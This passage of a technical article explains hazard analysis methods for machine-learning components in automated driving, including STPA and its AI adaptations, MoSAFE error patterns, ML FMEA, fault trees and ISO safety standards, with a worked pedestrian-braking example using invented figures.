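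| Too early, too late or out of order | U5: The controller commands braking half a second late when a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | U6: The controller stops braking after one second when a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | U7: The controller keeps braking hard after the pedestrian has left the path, while a vehicle follows closely | H2 |

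In U6, the car brakes hard for one second, travelling about 10 metres and slowing to 21 km/h, with the pedestrian 5 metres ahead. It would have stopped before reaching her if the braking had continued.

As in the kerb analysis, each entry describes the real situation and leaves out what the controller detects, because that belongs with the causes in step 4. The team keeps U1 on the list even though the driver might brake, because STPA considers the worst case and a safeguard may fail.

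Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", but that claim covers only the forms an unsafe command can take, not the contexts in which it is unsafe. A team could consider all four types and still miss U2, U3 and U7 if it never thought of the vehicle behind.

The same types apply to people. One unsafe control action for the driver is:

- D1: The driver does not brake when a person is in the car's path and the automatic braking is off. [H1]

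*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) predicts that errors of timing and duration will be especially hard to overcome in AI systems that people supervise, because the AI can act faster than its supervisors.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could occur, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect. To explain an unsafe control action, the team looks for a broken controller, faulty decision rules, an unsafe command from another controller, or a process model that does not match reality. A safe command might not work if, for example, a controller correctly commands braking but the road is too icy for the car to slow.

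Suppose the team has chosen the design in which a light sensor switches off the automatic braking at dusk. A loss scenario for D1 could read:

> The driver has used the automatic braking for months, and it once stopped the car for a child. On her way home at dusk, the light sensor switches the braking off and the dashboard lamp goes out. The lamp often goes out briefly under trees, so she no longer pays attention to it. A man steps into the road 20 metres ahead. She sees him but waits for the car to brake. After one second she realises it will not, and brakes hard. By then the car has covered 14 of the 20 metres, and it hits the man at about 35 km/h.

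Without that second of waiting, and ignoring her reaction time, the car would have stopped in about 12 metres. The sensor, the lamp and the controller all met their specifications. A better detector would not have helped, because the function that used it was off. The scenario points to changes in the feedback, such as adding a warning sound or, to stop the lamp flickering, setting a minimum time before the function switches back on.

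Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in this step is listing single causes, such as "lamp too small", without a scenario. Such a list would not show how the trees, the lamp and the driver's past experience combined.

### What STPA adds to guide words

STPA adds little to SHARD for the brake command alone. "Not provided" matches SHARD's omission, "provided" matches commission, and both methods cover late braking and the wrong force. STPA also covers U6, which fits no SHARD type, but a team could fill that gap by adding one guide word to SHARD.

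The larger gain is that STPA does not require an unsafe action to be a deviation from intended behaviour. U3 describes exactly what the designers want the car to do, but it belongs on the list because it leads to H2. In a guide-word study, the team would need an extra row for behaviour "as intended" to find it. STPA also analyses the driver's commands, and has the team ask what information the driver and the controller each have. D1 is hard to find by starting from the function "brake for a pedestrian in the path", because that function is off when the accident happens.

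A guide-word study can cover some of this if the team includes people in the study, as HAZOP-UML does. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA found every causal scenario that traditional methods found, and others besides, in all of the many comparisons. They developed the method and cite workshop presentations as evidence, so independent tests such as *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) deserve more weight.

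### Extending the diagram to the people who train the system

The control structure above covers only the car's operation on the road, so it doesn't include anyone who could have left wheelchair users out of the training images. This limitation is common. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components or to related robots and vehicles, and found that only two modelled development as well as operation.

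Qi and colleagues propose a version called DeepSTPA, which adds the developers and the layers of the neural network to the diagram. They tried it on an automatic emergency-braking system that learns by trial and error. The unsafe control actions they found include a developer specifying the system's goals incompletely and a developer choosing a wrong training setting. They rate DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and ordinary STPA as "partial". This comparison is weak, because a diagram with more commands will naturally yield more unsafe ones. They also rate the time and cost of DeepSTPA as high.

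Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, examined how far STPA carries over to different kinds of AI. Others have recently begun to apply it to frontier AI models, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). Rismani and colleagues chose three systems:

- **Sepsis alert.** A linear regression model, which adds up weighted measurements, estimates the risk of late-onset sepsis in premature babies. A clinician makes the final decision.
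- **Insulin dosing.** A reinforcement learning program, which learns from rewards, adjusts the dose in an artificial pancreas without a person's involvement.
- **Storyboarding.** Artists use generative models that turn text into images to plan videos.

Rismani analysed each system, and her co-authors reviewed the results. For the sepsis alert, she relied on one meeting with its developers and a published article. For the insulin program, she met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image models, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The work produced nine control diagrams and a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

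Rismani and colleagues hardly had to modify the search for unsafe control actions, and the search for loss scenarios also worked well. They adapted the earlier steps more, widening the losses to include privacy, creativity and diversity. They also drew the system's boundary around activities such as data collection, model development and use, because developers control their data and design choices but have little control over what a model learns internally.

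In the control diagrams, a component's role depends on how people use it. For example, a sepsis alert is feedback if the clinician may ignore it, but it in effect controls her if the hospital requires her to act on it.

They added loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use change a system faster than its safeguards change. They regard this class as unique to AI, although the handbook already lists decision rules that become inadequate as things change. Some of their hazards also fit the handbook's definition of a hazard poorly. For example, "The system creates a model or output that does not meet performance requirements" is closer to a cause than to a dangerous state of the whole system.

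Rismani and colleagues claim that PHASE can reveal hazards that arise between components, bring social harms into the analysis, trace a harm to whoever can prevent it, and track hazards that emerge as a system changes. In their best example, a sepsis model passes an accuracy audit but still contributes to a death because a clinician trusts a wrong alert or misreads it. Auditing the model alone would not reveal that hazard.

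The three cases are evidence that an analyst can use STPA on quite different AI systems. They are weaker evidence for the benefits of PHASE, since nobody analysed the same systems with ordinary STPA or another method. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst, that the analysis takes time and expertise, and that three cases cannot represent all of AI. They also note that the terms "control" and "feedback" poorly describe collaboration between people.

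### RL-STPA: testing a learned policy in parts

Reinforcement learning poses a particular problem for STPA. The program, or agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns a policy, a rule that selects an action for each situation. When a neural network represents the whole policy, the analyst has no separate "avoid the tree" command to put in a diagram.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) divide the task instead of the network. Their agent flies a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They trained it on the whole mission for 20 million time steps, then split the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Training on the whole mission lets the agent learn strategies that combine several goals, while testing one phase at a time makes its weaknesses easier to find. Analysts can also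 divide a task using expert knowledge, or by grouping situations where the network's internal activity is similar.

For each phase, the analysts treat the expected behaviour as a command and apply the four types of unsafe control action to it. "Not provided", for example, becomes a failure to avoid an obstacle. The analysts then search for loss scenarios by varying conditions such as sensor noise, delays, fog and wind in regular steps and recording when the agent behaves unsafely.

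The published results cover obstacle avoidance. The drone had to get past a tree and reach a point on the other side:

| Wind speed (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The success rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. They conclude that the agent is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, provided the obstacles do not vary in size.

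Their own data give reasons to doubt that conclusion. They define coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle as a hazard, and the drone did so even with a single tree and no wind. They counted those flights as successes because the drone did not crash, but STPA aims to prevent hazards as well as crashes. They also flew only 20 flights for each scenario they describe in detail. If they did the same at 4.5 m/s, the 95% success rate means one failure in 20 flights, which is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 25%.

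It is also hard to tell how much STPA contributed to the finding, since an engineer could have tested the drone in wind without it. STPA did supply a definition of danger that included close passes as well as crashes, and without it the close passes would have been easy to ignore. Senczyszyn and colleagues used the test results to add wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but they did not publish how the drone performed after retraining. They acknowledge that people still have to divide the task by hand, that the tests may miss rare cases, and that a real drone may behave differently from a simulated one.

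### Objections and replies

Critics object that STPA takes a lot of work. The cooperative-driving team found one of its steps especially slow and repetitive. Leveson and Thomas reply that STPA took fewer resources than traditional methods in the comparisons they know of, and that a team can save effort by starting with a coarse diagram. Software may also help, though it probably saves more time on writing than on thinking. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, present a free tool that uses language models to complete parts of the analysis, and they report high accuracy. But *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), a case study with ChatGPT, holds that every step requires expert knowledge. Such tools can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to one and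 found, among other things, that it could email a report with unresolved validation errors.

The analysis also depends on the control diagram. Leveson and Thomas argue that mistakes about who controls whom usually matter little. If a team draws a command as feedback, it will not examine the command in step 3, but it will ask in step 4 what happens if the feedback is missing or late. This argument does not cover a person or vehicle that the team leaves out. Results can also differ between analysts. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, had two teams analyse the same system with a version of STPA for security. The teams identified most of the same hazards, but the first team had not anticipated 11 of the second team's 21 scenarios. Some disagreement was to be expected because the teams had different roles and knowledge of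 the system, but it still seems unwise to rely on a single team's list.

STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether a risk is low enough to accept. Leveson and Thomas consider this an advantage early in a project, because nobody can know the likelihood of a hazard before the design exists, software does not fail at random as worn parts do, and people estimate rare events badly. Leveson and Thomas also report that real projects have dismissed plausible scenarios as extremely unlikely. Teams can rank scenarios by the severity of the losses instead. Their arguments are good reasons not to discard U1 on a guess that it is rare. But to decide whether a detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand is good enough, a team has to measure how often the detector misses people in the situations that STPA has identified.

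The last objection is that step 4 requires the analyst to ask what a controller's process model contained, but nobody can read a process model out of a neural network's parameters. The adaptations offer partial replies. PHASE focuses on the people who develop and use the network, DeepSTPA on its layers, and RL-STPA on its behaviour in tests. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their tests reveal correlations between conditions and failures, not the causes of the network's decisions.

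The example car largely avoids this problem because its brake controller has hand-written rules and engineers can read the list of boxes it receives. If the team replaced the detector and controller with a single network, they could still list U1 to U7, since these describe only commands and situations. But if the car failed to brake for a man in the road, the team would have trouble telling whether the network had failed to detect him or had detected him but did not brake.

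## How errors of a learned component lead to a hazard

The engineers who train the example car's detector need a measurable target, which the list of unsafe control actions does not provide. A detector can make thousands of errors in a day, most of which endanger nobody. To set a target that prevents U1, in which the controller does not command braking for a person in the path, the team has to know which errors can cause U1, in which situations, and how long they must last to do so.

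### Hazard contribution modes

A hazard contribution mode is a way in which the output of a learned component can help to put the whole system into a hazardous state. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, define four of these modes using two distinctions:

- **Expected or unexpected.** Expected output matches the performance that developers saw when they validated the model. Unexpected output is something they neither anticipated nor observed.
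- **Accurate or with error.** Accurate output stays within a set distance of the truth, or of the best possible value where no truth exists. Anything further away counts as "with error", even if it still meets the requirements.

Safety has a separate threshold, which engineers should derive from the limits of the whole system. An output can therefore be accurate and unsafe, or inaccurate and safe. Only unsafe outputs count as hazard contribution modes. For the pedestrian detector, the four modes could look like this:

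| Mode | What the detector does | What the car does | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | It marks a person standing on the pavement | It brakes hard for her while a vehicle follows closely | H2 |
| Expected with error | It draws a box slightly too small, as it did in validation | It places the pedestrian too far away and brakes late | H1 |
| Unexpected and accurate | It marks workers riding on the open back of a lorry, a case nobody considered | It brakes hard as if they were standing in the road, while a vehicle follows closely | H2 |
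| Unexpected with error | It misses a man in dark clothes in front of a dark hedge | It does not brake | H1 |

Hazards are easiest to overlook when the learned component's output is accurate. In one example from Smith and colleagues, an unmanned aircraft has learned to bank left to avoid collisions, which works in many situations. When another aircraft appears head-on at short range, the rules of the air require both to bank right. Banking left is optimal by the program's own measure, but it could cause a collision.

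Hazard contribution modes differ from the failure modes in FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), which lists how each part or step can fail and traces the effects up through the system. Some failure modes endanger nobody, and a component can contribute to a hazard without failing. Smith and colleagues recommend using hazard contribution modes together with FMEA.

The classification also helps a team choose a remedy. Developers can reduce expected modes by adding the dangerous conditions to the training and validation data and penalising dangerous errors more heavily during training. They cannot rely on these methods for situations they have not thought of, so unexpected modes also need protection in the running system, such as monitors, a safe fallback or a second component of a different design.

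However, an error's mode depends on what the team knows. Once the team has recorded that the detector misses people in dark clothes at dusk, the same miss becomes "expected", although the car is no safer. Smith and colleagues also do not say how to derive the safety threshold, and they describe it by the size of an error, not its duration. Duration may matter more for a detector that processes many images a second.

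### Patterns of error over time

STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model, adds duration to the chain from triggering condition to harm in ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). A "hazardous error pattern" specifies how large a component's errors must be, and how long they must last, to make the vehicle behave dangerously. A "hazardous behaviour pattern" specifies the dangerous behaviour itself and how long it must last, for example "braking stops for at least two seconds in total during an approach".

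A companion method, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), works backwards from the vehicle's behaviour to the errors that could cause it:

1. Engineers model the vehicle, the road and the intended driving rule, and check that a vehicle following the rule does not crash.
2. They inject deviations, such as interruptions in braking, to find out how long each must last to cause a crash and how severe the crash would be.
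3. They add the individual components to the model. Starting at the brakes and moving back towards the sensor, they work out which errors in each component's input would produce the dangerous output.
4. They stop at the learned component, because they cannot reason backwards through a neural network. Instead, they limit how often it may produce the hazardous error pattern, and test whether it stays within that limit.

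The developers derive the limit from the crash rate they are willing to accept. They divide this rate among driving situations, allow for how often each situation occurs, and allocate a share to each component.

In the example used to illustrate the MoSAFE method, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 54 km/h and should brake gently to stop five metres short. If braking is interrupted for less than 1.97 seconds in total, the car can always recover by braking harder. If the total is longer, it may crash, and above 3.57 seconds the crash may be in the most severe injury class.

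One long interruption in detection is more dangerous than several short ones with the same total duration. In the example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at about 22 km/h, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds can lead to the same impact. The engineers can therefore set a conservative limit on the total duration without analysing every possible sequence of interruptions. At ten images a second, no crash of this kind can happen if the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of 150 frames.

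A tracker, which remembers objects between frames, makes the calculation harder. The tracker in this example drops an object only after a set number of consecutive missed frames, so some sequences with 19 misses are harmless. Because the exact set of dangerous sequences is hard to specify, the engineers treat every sequence with 19 or more misses as hazardous. This makes the requirement stricter than necessary, but it still covers every dangerous sequence in the model.

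The developers then tested the method on real automated-driving software in a detailed simulator. They adjusted the model to match the software and the car, and it predicted that 16 consecutive misses would be safe, nine of which the tracker would bridge. They ran each of five longer sequences 100 times, starting the misses at the moment the model identified as most dangerous:

| Consecutive missed frames | Runs that ended in a collision |
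|---|---|
| 23 | 0% |
| 24 | 17% |
| 27 | 100% |

The prediction was cautious mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible during the interruption. The developers concluded that a safety case could limit the probability of 24 or more misses in the 56 frames the car needs to stop. That limit removes the model's safety margin. Zero collisions in 100 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of almost 3%, so 23 misses may not be entirely safe.

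The threshold also depends on the car and the scenario. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a similar case with a stopped car, in which the tracker loses the object after nine consecutive misses and five more lead to a crash. It counts a miss as hazardous only within a certain region of the image, which excludes errors about objects not in the car's way.

ISO 21448 asks teams to identify triggering conditions, but MoSAFE argues that this may be neither feasible nor necessary, because a missed detection can result from image noise or from something in the scene's appearance that nobody can describe. It proposes instead dividing the operating conditions into classes, such as kinds of weather and road user, and measuring how often the hazardous error pattern occurs in each. But a class such as "pedestrians at dusk" could include many people in light clothing,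 whose good results hide the poor results for people in dark clothing. The team therefore still needs to know some triggering conditions to choose useful classes, and MoSAFE recommends using lists of them for this purpose.

The method is less suitable for a single network that turns images directly into brake commands, because engineers cannot interpret its internal signals well enough to define a miss. The published safety-case template also leaves out the driver, so the example team would have to add the driver to it.

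### The same accuracy with very different risks

This calculation for the example car uses invented figures. The camera takes 20 images a second, there is no tracker, and the car brakes fully as soon as the detector marks a pedestrian. At 50 km/h the car travels about 0.7 metres between images and needs about 12.1 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 18.5 metres ahead, the car can still stop after the detector misses her in nine images, but hits her after ten. A collision takes five misses if she steps out 15 metres ahead, and 41 if she steps out 40 metres ahead.

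Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent of one another, the probability P of missing all of n given frames is the miss rate p multiplied by itself n times:

P = pⁿ = 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000001, or about 1 in 10 trillion

Now suppose that a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next with probability q = 90%. The first miss still has a probability of 5%, but each of the other nine has a probability of 90%:

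P = p × qⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.019, or about 2%

This is about 200 billion times the first result, although the detector finds the pedestrian in 95% of frames in both cases. A third detector, with a worse score, shows how misleading the percentage can be:

| Frames missed | Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a run of misses | Chance of missing ten given frames |
|---|---|---|---|
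| 5% | 5% (independent) | About 1 frame | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| 5% | 90% | 10 frames | About 1 in 50 |
| 10% | 50% | 2 frames | About 1 in 5,000 |

The third detector misses twice as many frames as the second but is about 100 times less likely to miss all ten frames that matter, so a team that chose between them by accuracy would pick the second, which is more dangerous.

The assumption matters even more when the team calculates a permitted error rate. If the team accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing all ten frames, the detector could miss 40% of frames overall if misses are independent, but only about 0.026%, or one frame in 3,900, with 90% persistence.

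In practice, missed detections tend to persist. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings, such as a pedestrian's dark clothes, which remain much the same from one moment to the next. The paper proposes giving each tracked object a hidden "detectable" state that can persist over time, with independent misses as a special case.

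Even the 90% figure may be too optimistic, because it is an average. The detector might soon recover from most misses but never detect a few of the pedestrians. In the extreme case, such as the detector that misses the same one stop sign in 20 in every frame, the chance of a long run of misses is 5%, however many frames the hazard requires. The team should therefore measure runs of misses directly, especially for groups it suspects the detector handles badly, rather than extrapolate from pairs of frames.

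*The missing link* (2021) presents a safety-case template for perception. The template uses a "linking expression", a formula that connects errors in single frames to hazardous sequences. The expression can differ for each operating condition, because the condition can change how the errors relate to one another. The template also covers errors other than missed detections. For example, repeated errors in the position of an oncoming vehicle can lead to a wrong estimate of its speed, and the car may then turn left in front of it.

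A monitor that observes the detector over several frames might give some warning of persistent misses. *TRIM* (2026) describes one for a detector that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The monitor summarises activity inside the neural network across successive frames, and it identified missed objects better than a matched monitor that used single frames. The study is preliminary and does not present the monitor as sufficient to assure safety by itself.

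### From the hazard to the detector's requirements

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is guidance from the University of York on building a safety case for a learned component. Borg and colleagues followed it for their emergency-braking system. A team first has to analyse the whole system and decide what the component must contribute to its safety, because AMLAS does not identify the car's hazards. The developers then write performance requirements, which state how well the component must do its job, and robustness requirements, which state the range of conditions in which it must do so.

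For the example car, with invented figures, the steps could be:

1. **Hazard:** The car is on course to hit a pedestrian and does not slow in time (H1).
2. **Requirement for the car:** At up to 50 km/h, the car stops before reaching a person who steps out at least 18.5 metres ahead.
3. **Requirement for the detector:** The detector marks the person before it has missed her in ten consecutive frames.
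4. **Performance requirement:** The detector fails to do this in no more than 1 in 10,000 such encounters.
5. **Robustness requirement:** The performance requirement holds separately for people on foot and in wheelchairs, in light and dark clothing, in daylight and at dusk, and on dry and wet roads.

The word "separately" prevents a good average from hiding poor detection of wheelchair users. H2 needs its own requirement that limits false boxes. Otherwise, the developers could meet the requirements for H1 by lowering the detector's confidence threshold, which would produce more false boxes.

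Writing requirements like these is much easier than showing that a detector meets them. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure for each group and condition it makes a separate claim about. Frames from the same encounter do not count as independent tests, because their errors are correlated. Simulation can provide more encounters, but the team must then show that the detector makes similar errors on simulated and real images.

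### ML FMEA: failures in the steps that produce a model

A detector may miss wheelchair users because someone wrote a poor request for training images. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Pai (2019) asked whether it is common to list failures of a component together with failures of its development. He pointed out that mistakes in development can cause failures in the component. HILLS, the layered HAZOP by Qi and colleagues, likewise has a separate level for building a model.

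Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, concentrate on that work. They adapt the process FMEA, which manufacturers use to find weaknesses in production, to a machine-learning "pipeline" of 11 steps:

1. Decide which data to request
2. Gather the data
3. Import them into storage
4. Check their quality
5. Clean and convert them
6. Train the model
7. Adjust its settings
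8. Examine its performance and errors
9. Deploy it
10. Validate it on data it has not seen
11. Learn from how it performs in use

For each step, a template suggests failures, causes and good practices. The team then rates severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number. A high number indicates that the step needs attention. A row for the example car, with invented ratings, could read:

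| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Decide which data to request |
| Guide word | Missing |
| Failure mode | The training set contains no wheelchair users |
| Cause | The request asks for images of "people walking" |
| Effect on the car | The detector misses a wheelchair user and the car does not brake (H1) |
| Current control | The data team checks the number of images |
| Ratings | Severity 10 × occurrence 4 × detection 8 = 320 |
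| Action | Have people who know the streets review the request, and test separately on images of wheelchair users |
| Ratings after the action | Severity 10 × occurrence 2 × detection 3 = 60 |

Counting images would not reveal the problem, so its detection rating is poor. The review makes the mistake less likely, and the separate test makes it easier to notice. Neither changes the severity, because being hit by a car is just as harmful as before. The final score is 60, but a minor nuisance rated 3 × 4 × 5 would get the same score. A team that ranks risks only by this product could therefore give the nuisance the same priority as a potentially fatal problem.

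The template is a useful checklist, particularly for engineers who already know FMEA, but some of the remedies it lists do not fit the failures they are meant to address. For example, it suggests optimising the model's settings when the wrong algorithm was chosen, and checking data quality when data imports are delayed. The pipeline also places deployment before validation. Schmitt and colleagues do recommend performance thresholds that a model must meet before deployment, but a team building a safety-critical system should also complete its validation by then. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the method still needed a practical demonstration.

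Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) address part of this in a follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action*. They add two steps and illustrate them with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. "Step Zero" defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. A new fifth step covers building the ground truth, such as hand-drawn boxes around pedestrians, or the reward signal for a system that learns by trial and error. Schmitt and colleagues also found the traditional rating criteria ambiguous for machine learning, and wrote new ones for severity, occurrence and detection.

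Step Zero fixes an important problem in the first version, which began with requests for data when a team might not yet know which gaps in the data could hurt someone. The new fifth step is equally relevant to the example car, because the people who drew the boxes left out wheelchair users. Schmitt and colleagues now describe the method as proven. The two applications are evidence that teams can use it, but only a comparison on the same system could show that it finds more than ordinary FMEA or HILLS.

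### Fault trees and hidden links between failures

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top and traces it down to its causes. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. For the example car, H1 requires the automatic braking to fail AND the driver not to brake in time. The automatic braking fails if the detector misses the pedestrian for too long OR the brakes respond too weakly.

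In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues use fault trees to set numerical targets for learned components. They begin with a HAZOP, connect each cause to its consequences through a chain of events, and build the tree from these chains. They then choose a tolerable probability for the top event, for example by comparing with human performance, and divide it among the causes. If the learned component's probability of failure exceeds its share, the developers retrain it or improve other parts of the system.

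For an OR gate, adding the probabilities of the causes never underestimates the risk, even if the causes are linked. For an AND gate, engineers usually multiply the probabilities, which is correct only if the causes are independent. If the causes tend to occur together, the real risk can be much higher than the product.

Successive images break the assumption of independence, as the missed-frames calculation showed. Dong and colleagues measure a classifier by its probability of misclassifying a random input, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use. Their definition assumes that successive inputs are independent. This suits a program that sorts unrelated photographs, but a team that uses the measure in a fault tree for the example car should not raise it to the tenth power to estimate the probability of ten misses in a row. It is safer to treat the whole run of misses as a single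 event in the tree and measure how often it occurs, as MoSAFE does.

Two sensors can also fail together, so multiplying their miss rates can understate the joint risk. Suppose the team adds a second camera with a different detector, and each detector misses one pedestrian in 100 for long enough to cause H1. Multiplication gives a joint risk of 1 in 10,000. But suppose all the misses happen in poor light, which accounts for one encounter in ten. Each detector then misses one pedestrian in ten in poor light. Even if the detectors fail independently there, both miss the same pedestrian in 1 in 1,000 encounters, ten times the estimate. If they also learned from the same images, they might miss the same people in poor light, and the joint risk could approach 1 in 100.

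MoSAFE acknowledges this limitation. Its fault tree treats missed objects and errors in the car's speed estimate as independent, which it considers justified for its system. For redundant sensors, it recommends defining an error pattern that covers both sensors at once. The example team could measure such a pattern by recording both detectors' outputs in the same encounters, including enough encounters in poor light.

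The AND gate between the automatic braking and the driver is harder to quantify. The man in dark clothes is difficult for the driver to see for the same reason that the detector misses him. She may also wait for the automatic braking, as in the loss scenario at dusk, which makes her less likely to brake in time when the detector has failed. Her reaction time, measured when she knows she has to brake herself, would therefore make the car look safer than it is. A driving simulator in which the automatic braking usually works but occasionally misses someone would give a more relevant figure, provided that drivers use it long enough to start trusting it.

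## How standards require hazards to be analysed and ranked

A team with limited time must decide whether H1 or H2 deserves more of it, and how low each risk must be. Safety standards specify how to analyse hazards, and several also specify how to rank them. Most ranking schemes predate learned components, and they differ on whether engineers should estimate the likelihood of a software failure.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

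ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctioning electronics, dates from 2011 and had its second edition in 2018. The team imagines a malfunction in a particular driving situation and gives three ratings:

- **Severity (S0 to S3):** how badly people could be hurt, from no injuries to fatal ones.
- **Exposure (E0 to E4):** how often the situation arises, from practically never to almost every journey.
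- **Controllability (C0 to C3):** how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. At C1 at least 99% of people would manage it, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer.

The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower totals, or a zero in any category, ordinary quality management is enough.

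For the example car, the ratings could be:

| | H1: no braking for a pedestrian | H2: needless hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A person steps out close ahead and the driver has not seen her | Another vehicle follows closely |
| Severity | S3: a car at 50 km/h can kill her | S2: people in the following vehicle, or a motorcyclist, could be badly hurt |
| Exposure | E2: someone steps out this close a few times a year | E4: it happens on almost every city journey |
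| Controllability | C3: neither she nor the driver has time to react | C3: the following driver cannot stop in time |
| Total | 8, ASIL B | 9, ASIL C |

The C3 rating for H2 is based on an assumed gap of about 10 metres between the example car and the car behind it. If the following driver takes one second to react and then brakes as hard as the example car, her car hits it at about 28 km/h.

Although H1 is more likely to kill, needless braking gets the stricter level because its exposure is higher. A failure to brake matters only in the few moments when someone steps out, while needless braking is dangerous whenever another vehicle is close behind. The ratings do not include the likelihood of the malfunction. The ASIL determines how hard the developers must work to make it unlikely.

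The result for H1 depends heavily on judgement. If the team assumes that an attentive driver would brake anyway, controllability becomes C1, the total falls to 6, and H1 needs only ordinary quality management. Counting every drive past pedestrians as exposure instead raises E2 to E4 and gives H1 the strictest level, D. Once people rely on automatic braking, as the driver who waited for the car to brake at dusk did, a car whose automatic braking fails is worse than a car without it, so the low rating cannot be defended by treating the two as equally safe.

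### Why an ASIL gives no target for the detector

For conventional software, the ASIL determines which development methods the standard recommends and how strongly. At levels B and C, it highly recommends tests that take every branch in the code. At D, it also highly recommends tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, which must occur less than once in 10 million operating hours at level C and less than once in 100 million at level D. It sets no such target for software, because software does not wear out. A wrong comparison in the brake controller's code causes the same mistake every time the same conditions occur, so the standard relies on careful development to prevent such mistakes.

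Careful development of the detector's code gives little evidence of what the detector has learned. A neural network performs much the same calculations on every image, so a few photographs of an empty street could exercise nearly every branch and satisfy the coverage test, even if the detector missed every wheelchair user. This problem arises because nobody can deduce from the code whether the detector's output is right. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a trade article, instead attributes the problem to the standard's assumption that software is deterministic. That seems wrong, because a trained detector can easily be built to give the same output whenever it receives the same image.

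The team also cannot directly apply the hardware target to missed frames. The detector's target has to limit dangerous runs of missed frames, and an ASIL does not include the braking distances and error patterns that determine which runs are dangerous.

### What other vehicle standards ask for

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. The team judges severity and controllability to decide which hazards need further work, but assigns no ASIL. It then sets an acceptance criterion, such as causing no more injuries than comparable human drivers, and turns it into a validation target, such as a number of hours without the hazardous behaviour. The team also searches for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and must look for dangerous scenarios not yet identified.

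ISO/PAS 8800, or ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), takes over once the vehicle analysis has given the AI system a safety requirement. It applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and focuses on machine learning, without going into particular methods such as deep neural networks. According to Hawkins, its demands include the following:

- Each refined requirement traces back to a requirement for the vehicle, an assumption or critical scenario, or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency.
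- The team analyses the AI system's outputs and, where reasonably practicable, the parts inside it.
- The team analyses the data sets for gaps that could break a safety requirement.
- If the system meets its requirements only for some inputs, the team tells the developers of the surrounding system.

The last duty matters for the example car because the detector's developers cannot ban driving at dusk or add a radar. The car's developers can, but only if they hear about the weakness.

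ISO is already replacing the document. ISO (2026) lists proposals, dated 10 February 2026, for one part on definitions and concepts and another on general requirements. ISO has since registered both as projects, an early stage of drafting. The general requirements are meant to apply to any AI technology, so that later parts can add detail for methods such as machine learning.

UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, is written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so the example car is outside its scope. It requires a safety case but lets the developer choose the analysis method. It provides long lists of prompts about hazards, faults, road users and machine learning instead of a ranking scheme. The safety case must address the mandatory prompts and explain any departure from those labelled "required". The prompts help developers avoid overlooking groups such as wheelchair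 users, but only if the lists include those groups.

### A missed stop sign in the BSI use case

BSI, the British standards body, published Hawkins's worked example of ISO/PAS 8800, in which an automated car recognises traffic signs with a camera and a YOLO detector. One of its hazards is that the car drives past a stop sign without stopping. The analysis proceeds roughly like this:

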